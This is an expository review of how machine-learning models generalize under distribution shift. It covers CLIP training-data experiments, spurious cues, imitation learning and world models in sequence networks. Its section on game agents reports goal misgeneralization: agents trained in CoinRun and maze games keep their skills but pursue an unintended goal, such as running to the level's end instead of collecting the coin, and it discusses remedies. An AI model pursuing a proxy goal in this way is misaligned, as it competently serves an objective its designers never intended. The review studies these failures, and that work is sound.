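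These are the average accuracies, in percent, on the cleaned test sets. Every training set had about 57 million images.

| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

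When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The relative loss stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not reduce it.

The models' effective robustness points to different explanations of Fang's result for natural images and for renditions. On shifted tests made of natural images, such as ImageNetV2, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as CLIP trained on the full collection, so varied photographs were enough. On renditions, most of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models came from training on renditions.

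An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above guessing among hundreds of objects. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on natural images alone may give an accuracy somewhat lower than 17.8%. In a separate test of the filter, 5% of the images it accepted as natural were not. At that rate, LAION-Natural would contain nearly three million misclassified images, some of them renditions.

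### New styles and new combinations

LAION-Natural is an extreme case because it has almost no variety of style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested domain generalization, where the training data contain many styles but not the one in the test. It also tested compositional generalization, where the model has seen the style and the object but never together. For example, the model has to recognize a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

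They trained small CLIP models on mostly natural images and added pictures in up to five other styles. The test always used the same 15 kinds of object in one style, and the model had to choose among 345 kinds. The amount of training data was similar in all conditions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
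| Natural images only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Natural images and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Natural images and the test style, without the 15 objects | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All styles, but none of the 15 objects in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All styles and all objects | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on a variety of styles clearly helped with unseen sketches. For sketches, adding the other four styles to natural images closed 43% of the gap between training on natural images only and training on everything. The other four styles closed 8% of the gap for quick drawings, which are crude doodles, and none of it for paintings. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings helped little or did slight harm. This is roughly what the coverage explanation predicts,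 since the benefit extended to similar styles and shrank as the styles became less alike.

Generated pictures seem to have the same limits. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs per class and used an image generator to add pictures in other styles. Accuracy rose considerably on clipart, paintings and sketches, but only slightly on quick drawings, probably because the generator could not produce anything similar.

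The third and fourth rows of Kempf's table show that sketches of the other 330 objects did not help the model recognize sketches of the missing 15. Accuracy was slightly lower than with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. No sketch in the training data shows a lion, for example, so the sketched style is evidence against the answer "lion". To test this, they replaced the sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with natural images and sketches only, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with all the styles.

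The size of the harm is uncertain. The differences for sketches in the table are at most two points, close to the variation between training runs. Kempf and colleagues also used a base of 12 million web images that already included many sketches. With that base, the difference nearly disappeared when training included all the styles (51.7% against 51.2%), but it grew to almost seven points when sketches were the only added style. The gain of about eight points from the replacement is stronger evidence, and suggests that partial coverage of a style can create a spurious correlation between style and object, and that choosing different pictures in the same style avoids it. This may also explain why pruning LAION did so little damage in 2023, as the pruned collection still had many sketches of other things.

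Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe how a network could handle new combinations. Suppose that its internal features for a picture are the sum of one part for the style and one for the object. Then it needs no sketch of a lion, because

features(sketch, lion) = features(sketch, cat) + features(photo, lion) − features(photo, cat)

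They prove that if each image's features are exactly the sum of a style part and an object part, and these parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per style and per object are enough to classify all the rest.

Ordinary training produced such features only when the data were very varied. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on simple images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. When training included only one combination per value, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% lower even with up to four times as many images. When training covered more than three quarters of the combinations, the features became nearly additive and accuracy on the remaining ones exceeded 90% on most datasets. That coverage is far greater than the two combinations per value in the proof. CLIP's features were partly additive, with high accuracy on some properties and much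 lower accuracy on others.

Kempf's model recognized 50.7% of quick drawings when it had seen the object drawn that way in training, but only 1.7% when it had not. Removing the names of styles from the captions brought CLIP's final features for quick drawings closer to those for other styles, yet accuracy on the unseen objects fell to 0.7%. Quick drawings also shared fewer of the important neurons with other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the network processes quick drawings largely separately, so what it learned about lions in other styles doesn't help it recognize quick drawings of lions. This resembles the patchwork of local rules that the coverage explanation predicts, but the evidence is a comparison of internal activity, and they did not try to repair the failure by altering the network.

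They also found that language helped a little. CLIP was consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on similar images, perhaps because of its richer captions, although both improved when the training images covered more styles.

### Misleading cues in photographs

The LAION experiments are better evidence for the coverage explanation than the ties on DomainBed, because the researchers removed one kind of data, saw accuracy fall, and restored accuracy by putting such data back. A defender of the causal explanation can reply that renditions have simplified textures, so adding them breaks the link between texture and object that holds in photographs. The experiments can't decide between the two explanations because the researchers did not try a causal method on the same photographs. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) changes the method by fine-tuning CLIP to recognize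 an image's style without using style to identify the object, but it doesn't test whether the model has learned what causes what.

Sketches are also a poor substitute for interventions on a misleading cue. A sketch of a cow may leave out the grass, but it seldom replaces it with a beach, and a model can fail on the sketch because it never learned to interpret line drawings. Changes within photographs are more informative, and CLIP's advantage on them is less general. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs sorted by what was unusual about them. After accounting for overall accuracy, CLIP was more robust on six of ten factors, including texture, shape and colour. It was less robust to unusual poses and partly hidden objects, and no better with unusual backgrounds. The pattern depended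 on the source of the training images, but models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION all followed the same trend.

UrbanCars comes closer to an intervention, because its designers paste cars onto chosen backgrounds next to chosen objects, such as a pickup truck in a city beside a traffic light. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 image-text models on it. Accuracy on the worst combination of car, background and object was almost unrelated to the number of parameters (rank correlation 0.05), although larger models tended to do better on ImageNet (0.68). Worst-combination accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the training set. That correlation is compatible with Fang's finding about size, since a larger sample can raise accuracy without raising effective robustness.

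Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a 25-point difference between two collections of roughly two billion images to careful data selection alone. This claim is too strong, because models trained on a filtered and an unfiltered collection of about one billion images both averaged 62.0%.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model on many misleading cues can protect it against new ones. They started with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each cue, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

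None of the 15 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9% on the original questions, where guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores partly reflect the selection of questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The training experiment is more informative. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others (accuracy in percent):

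| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new cues | Llama, ordinary images | Qwen, new cues | Qwen, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary images | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Generated images with misleading cues | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Both | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Ordinary training on varied examples therefore corrected errors caused by cues that those examples did not include. The test has only about 25 questions, so each is worth about four points, but the gains are much larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that some of their ordinary accuracy had come from shortcuts. This is plausible because a shortcut such as inferring rain from an umbrella usually gives the right answer.

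The models may also have learned a cruder rule, which is to reject the obvious answer. That answer was always wrong in the training on misleading cues, so rejecting it would have worked there but would lower accuracy on ordinary images. The last row is some evidence against this. Rejecting the obvious answer would often have failed on the mixed data, yet both models kept more than two thirds of their gain on new cues. They still lost seven to nine points on ordinary images.

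## Game and driving agents that followed the wrong cue

Unlike a network that labels photographs, an agent (a program that chooses actions) affects what it encounters next, so a misleading cue can lead it further and further astray. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. These agents learn from their own interventions instead of passive observation. This gives them some protection against misleading cues, but their actions can't separate everything that occurs together in training.

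### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The player earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place.

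The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

In further tests, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. They also examined the critic, a second part of the system that learns during training to predict how much reward lies ahead. Its predictions were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, since the agent learned to go right and the critic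 learned to predict reward at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The coin did have some influence on the original agent, which missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and nearly 100 million possible training levels. Their original agent also ran to the end, and scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. They then varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end during training. When coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect them anywhere.

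The 2% of levels in the first study included examples of the test situation, so an agent could have learned from them directly. In the second study, the training levels had no coins in the left or middle part, yet agents trained in the ordinary way still generalized to those positions. The second result supports a stronger form of the coverage explanation, that variety also helps outside the range it covers. But a defender of the causal explanation can point out that the new levels broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, which is what an intervention on the coin's position would do.

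### Two goals with the same reward

In the original levels, a player who reaches the end also reaches the coin. The agent is rewarded for touching the coin, but a reward for reaching the end would give it practically the same total in every training level, whatever it did. Training adjusts the agent according to these totals, so the reward doesn't favor either goal over the other. More levels of the same kind don't help, and neither does exploration, because the agent can't move the coin.

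As with the birds that always appeared against blue sky, the rule learned depends on the learner's biases and, as Shah and colleagues note, partly on chance. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour goals that are simpler to recognize or that provide more frequent rewards. In another of their games, agents earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The agents trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When they were then placed in levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key, although half the keys were useless.

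It is hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases), so it followed colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

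Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices were fairly consistent. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and fitted a preference score for each object. For about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in the training required consistent preferences. Agents trained on one object and then on another kept some of their attraction to the first object's features, and Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a small model. Designers might one day use such predictions to anticipate which goal an agent will learn from ambiguous data, but so far they apply only to mazes with a few colours and shapes.

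A wrong goal does more harm when an agent is good at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and trained alongside a partner that often showed the right order. When they replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent received each penalty as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

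The amount of variety required also differs between games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent improved, but it kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues consider it a central difficulty that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deploying an agent.

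### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting the training process find the relevant variety of levels. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the unintended goal can fall more than some amount C short of the best possible score there. Suppose that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, that pursuing the unintended goal does no harm in the rest, and that scores range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal then loses at most α on average in training. Real training stops short of perfection, say within ε of the best average score, so if α is no larger than ε, it can produce this agent. If a larger share β of the levels is distinguishing when the agent is used, it can then fall short by more than βC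 on average.

Their alternative uses regret, which is how much less an agent earns than the best possible agent would in the same level. Training becomes a contest:

choose the agent to minimize [ max over mixtures of levels of the agent's expected regret ]

An adversary picks the levels on which the agent has the most regret. For instance, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, too little for ordinary training to correct reliably. But the adversary would choose only the rare mazes, where the mouse might lose almost the full point.

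Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on every mixture of the same levels. When the agent can see the whole level, this follows because a perfect agent has no regret in any level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and an agent within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level.

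The experiments used three maze games. Agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished it from the intended one, about 10% of levels in two games and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on those. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest version also made small changes to the stored levels and used the exact best possible score for each one. It was robust in all three games at every percentage tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

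A real user would not know the best possible score, so the practical methods use the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that level. This failed in the game with keys and chests. The agent seldom achieved a high score by luck in the distinguishing levels, so its regret seemed low and the adversary neglected them. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. If the training levels include no distinguishing ones, the adversary also needs a way to create them, which some of the tested versions lacked. The reward must also be correct in these rare levels, which designers may never have thought about.

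This work is good evidence for the coverage explanation, since only the choice of levels changed and the agent had no causal method built in. However, someone had to provide a simulator in which the cheese could move independently of the corner, and thus had to allow for the right intervention. (Theorems about agents with low regret under many such changes address whether they must have learned a causal model.)

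### Imitating a driver

Learning by trial and error is too dangerous for a car on a public road. A common alternative is behavioural cloning, which trains a network on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. The car then takes whatever action the network predicts.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. A network that sees only the road has to learn to brake for pedestrians, so it drives better with less information.

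Some made-up numbers show why training would favour the light. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames at a time, with 180 frames in between, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame after it ends, so it is 99% accurate on the recordings. A rule based on detecting pedestrians that is wrong in one frame in 50 is only 98% accurate. But on the road the light comes on only if the car has already braked, so a car that follows the first rule and starts with the light off will never brake.

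The driver's previous action is a confounder because it affects both the light and, since braking continues for a while, the next action. This makes the light and the next action correlated in the recordings. The correlation changes once the network chooses the actions, so new recordings of the same driver would not reveal the error.

The evidence from driving comes from an experiment by Dequan Wang and co-authors in the simulated city of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which de Haan and colleagues cite. One network received the car's recent path as an extra input. It predicted the recorded actions better but drove worse:

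| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures varied a lot, and the experiment did not identify which part of the path misled the network. The network failed in the way the dashboard story predicts, but the experiment is weaker evidence of why it failed.

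De Haan and colleagues tested the cause more directly in five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the network's inputs, in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Networks trained without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of recordings grew. Networks trained with it needed many more recordings to perform as well, or never did. All the networks had almost no error on recordings held back from training, so a standard check would not have revealed the problem.

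To repair the failure, de Haan and colleagues first described each situation with n separate variables. Any subset of these could be the causes of the expert's actions, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. They trained one network to cover them all:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of variables, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables the network may use. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each variable by its one or zero, which blanks out those marked zero. After training with random choices of G, the network could act on any subset of the variables. The researchers then let it play with different subsets, recorded the total score of each run, and used these scores to estimate how much each variable helped.

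The method closed most of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of runs, and it selected the true causes. In two Atari games, Pong and UpNDown, it matched a comparable network that had never seen the misleading number, and in the third it improved performance substantially. In Pong it kept the variables for the ball and paddles and discarded the one for the number. The researchers did not try the method on driving, where finding the right variables in a camera image would be harder. The method worked less well in MountainCar when they scrambled the variables so that each one mixed causes with non-causes.

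The result supports the causal explanation, because a search over possible causes needed very little new data. But part of the improvement may come from the scores, which contain information about success that the recordings lack. A second version of the method used no scores and asked the expert what to do in the situations where the different subsets led to the most conflicting actions. It improved performance in MountainCar and Hopper after a few questions but did not work in the Atari games.

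This second version can be compared with DAgger, a well-known method that is close to a pure coverage remedy. DAgger lets the imitator act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the imitator reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. To reach similar scores, DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Wider data therefore also fixed the failure, but it required far more expert answers than the second version did.

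Later work has looked for interventions that are easier to carry out. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither an expert to question nor a score, only the ability to choose the state in which the system starts. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never discards a variable that influenced the expert, and tests it on two simple control tasks. The problem also occurs when robots learn from people's preferences instead of copying actions. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), robots that used pairwise comparisons of behaviour to learn what people want picked up the wrong cues in three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

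### Actions mistaken for evidence

The imitators in de Haan's experiments saw everything the expert acted on but used the wrong part of it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses cases where the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. In its smallest example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

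As a prediction about the expert, this is correct. Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside:

P(prize | a) = 1,  P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The first probability is calculated by taking the choice a as evidence of where the prize is, which is right only if the person choosing knew. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion to take the choice as evidence when the person didn't know. The second probability is calculated by taking a as an intervention, using the same adjustment formula as in the hospital example, with the location of the prize in place of severity.

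They also show how it can prevent learning. In their example, a gambling machine has five arms. One pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the model's odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the pull multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in arm 3 every time it pulls that arm and loses.

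In one run, such a model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 pulls and never tried the best arm. It settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When Ortega and colleagues treated the model's pulls as interventions, so that only the payouts counted as evidence, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

Ortega and colleagues point out that more recordings don't solve this, because even data containing every possible sequence of actions and results would still lack what the expert knew. They propose letting the model make its own choices during training while an expert who knows the answer states at each step what the right action would have been. The model learns to predict these corrections from a history that includes its own uninformed choices, so it learns that its past actions carry no information about the hidden facts.

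The remedy uses an ordinary prediction loss, so a defender of the coverage explanation can count its interventional data as coverage. But working out which data are needed still takes a causal analysis. The problem is also smaller in practice than the example suggests if the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For instance, a language model with a detailed description of its task has less to infer from its own earlier sentences.

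### Learning to experiment from recordings

Despite these failures, agents can learn something about causes from recordings. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that recordings can teach an agent how to run experiments.

In the main test, each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new causal graph. An expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. The expert was then given the name of one variable and used the results of these experiments to make its value as high as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert from recordings alone. D had no direct or indirect influence on E in any of the training graphs. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E or part of the strongest path to it.

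The network ran the experiments, found the new link and achieved close to the best possible score. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value so far or relying on correlations. The expert's strategy matched the network's choices significantly better than any of these rules did. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the network experimented correctly on sets of five that it had never seen together. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could also generalize such strategies from a few examples in its prompt if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

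The result is compatible with Pearl's limit on passive observation, because the recordings showed interventions and their effects, and the network had to intervene during the test, where watching the variables without setting them was not enough. It also seems compatible with Ortega's analysis. The expert did not know the graph beforehand and based its actions on experiments shown in the recordings, so those actions did not depend on knowledge hidden from the network. Whether imitation works may depend less on how passive the training is than on whether the recordings include the information the demonstrator acted on.

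This favours the coverage explanation in one respect, since ordinary training on varied examples enabled the network to succeed with a causal link that those examples did not include. But the network learned a causal method, and the training data did not have to cover the new link because the network could collect the missing data itself. Collecting data by experiment is of little help where a single experiment could be disastrous.

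### Language-model agents that use tools

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, applies the distinction between seeing and doing to language models that operate tools, such as a shop's payment and shipping systems. Such an agent may plan its actions using a world model, which predicts how the systems will change. If a hidden factor affected both the recorded actions and their results, the world model's predictions can be wrong for the agent's own actions, as in the hospital example.

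Song and Cai prove a lower bound on this error. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the mean squared error of the best observational model, when the agent intervenes, is at least

γ² ‖Vμ‖²

The number γ measures how strongly the hidden factor influences the result, and V describes how that influence enters. The shift μ is the difference between the hidden factor's average when someone sets the action and its average when the same action occurs in the records. The bound follows from splitting the error into unavoidable noise and the squared gap between the observational prediction and the correct one. In the hospital example, the forecast for treated patients was 0.50 and the true figure under treatment was 0.65, so the squared gap is 0.0225 no matter how many records there are.

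If the hidden factor does not affect the result, γ is zero. The bound is then zero too, so there is no error of this kind for causal structure to remove. The shift μ is zero when the factor is unrelated to the choice of action, as in a randomized trial. Both conditions depend on the data or the world, so the theorem does not imply that every model trained by prediction will fail when it acts.

Simulations agreed with the formula. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the observational model's error rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. The gap between the two models shrank by about half, from 0.254 to 0.132, when the recorded action revealed more about the hidden factor.

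The results with actual agents are less clear. CausalCompose, Song and Cai's system, infers from past actions and responses which tools affect which others. It also checks each proposed action's prerequisites and predicted effects before carrying it out. These are the percentages of tasks completed in a text-based household simulation (ALFWorld) and in two simulated customer-service jobs (τ-bench):

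| | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose did best in all three, but correct causal knowledge alone had mixed effects. Agents given the true causal structure completed 42.5% of the 134 household tasks, one more task than agents without a world model. In the airline tasks, they scored almost ten percentage points lower than agents with the non-causal sequence model. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the two percentages are consistent with five and seven successes in 21 attempts. Song and Cai also warn against reading results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

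CausalCompose outperformed agents that were given the true causal structure, so its advantage must come from something other than more accurate causal knowledge. Its checks on each action are a likely reason. A separate comparison also suggests that the agents had trouble using the information they were given. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75%, with no change to the causal graph.

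## Probing sequence models of board games, city streets and planetary orbits

Accurate predictions don't show what a network trained on sequences has learned, just as a high score doesn't prove that an agent follows the intended cue. A network that predicts legal moves in a board game may be keeping track of the board, or it may have learned a long list of correlations between moves. If the causal explanation is right, a network that has learned only the correlations should fail when the moves become unusual. Researchers have studied this in small worlds whose rules they know exactly, where they can look for a world model, an internal representation of the current state (such as the position of every piece) and of how each step changes it.

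### Reading, editing and adapting

Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer passes a sequence through a stack of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from these activations. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the example "The cats run across the yard". A probe may detect from a language model's activations that the subject is plural, but the model does not necessarily use this information when it predicts "run" instead of "runs". Activations carry a lot of information about the input, whether or not later layers need it, and a powerful probe can also work out part of the answer itself.

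Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by editing its activations. They change the activations until these indicate a singular subject, let the model finish its computation, and see whether it now predicts "runs". Khorasani and colleagues judge such edits by completeness (whether the property changed as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stayed the same). Both matter because an edit that scrambles everything will also change the prediction.

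A third approach is to give the network new tasks and observe what it infers from a few examples. If it organizes its inputs by the true state of the world, it should quickly learn simple tasks that depend only on that state. (Some theorems instead recover a causal model from an agent's choices.)

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves doesn't give directly.

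Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy and 5.17% for a copy trained on about 112,000 championship games. To check that it had not memorized games, they removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. But different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training data may still have covered some of the positions in the missing games.

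Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% when applied to an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later showed that linear probes also work if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black and white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong variable. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, all learned the board layout.

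The edits are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations, from a middle layer upward, until the probe's output showed one square changed. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. The network thus used its representation of the board, even for boards that could not have been in any training data.

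The LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports signs that the network works out the board from many independent rules, each for a small area, rather than from a compact model of the game. One rule is that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. The game has 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and three of the network's layers contained neurons that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers called their report interim and could not rule out that the network had also learned a single neat algorithm.

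A patchwork may be close to the best this network can do. A commenter on the post pointed out that the obvious way to work out the board is to replay up to 60 moves in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. Another noted that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of local checks if a computer ran all the checks at once.

The patchwork may also explain the success on impossible boards. Such a board is probably a new arrangement of familiar local patterns, so rules that cover every pattern would handle it. This fits the coverage explanation. But the rules together form a world model that the network uses, and changing one disc in that model changes the network's predictions to match. In this game, a bag of heuristics and a world model are therefore compatible. Networks can also learn more than static rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence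 of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the strong chess engine Leela represents future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on them.

### Two tests of a street map

Other tests compare a network's outputs with the known rules, without using its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases two such tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states. The theorem implies that, in the simplest description of such a system, for any two different states some sequence of steps is allowed from one but not from the other.

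A made-up game shows how the tests work. It has two columns, each with room for three discs, and a move is legal if the chosen column has room. The sequences "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after both. The sequences "left, left" and "right, right" lead to different states. Either column is a legal next move in both states, but playing left twice in a row is legal only after "right, right". The distinction test checks whether the network accepts that continuation after "right, right" and rejects it after "left, left".

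A network that always accepts both columns has learned nothing about the board, but it would still predict legal moves until a column filled up. It would pass the compression test and fail the distinction test. Vafa and colleagues calculate that in a game with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a network that always accepts all seven predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

They applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". One training set contained the shortest routes for real taxi trips. Another varied the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic before finding the shortest routes, and a third contained random walks. In the detour tests, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with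 the legal turn that it considered least likely. All figures are percentages:

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Intersection read correctly by a probe | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression test passed | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| True differences found in the distinction test | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
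| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 51 |

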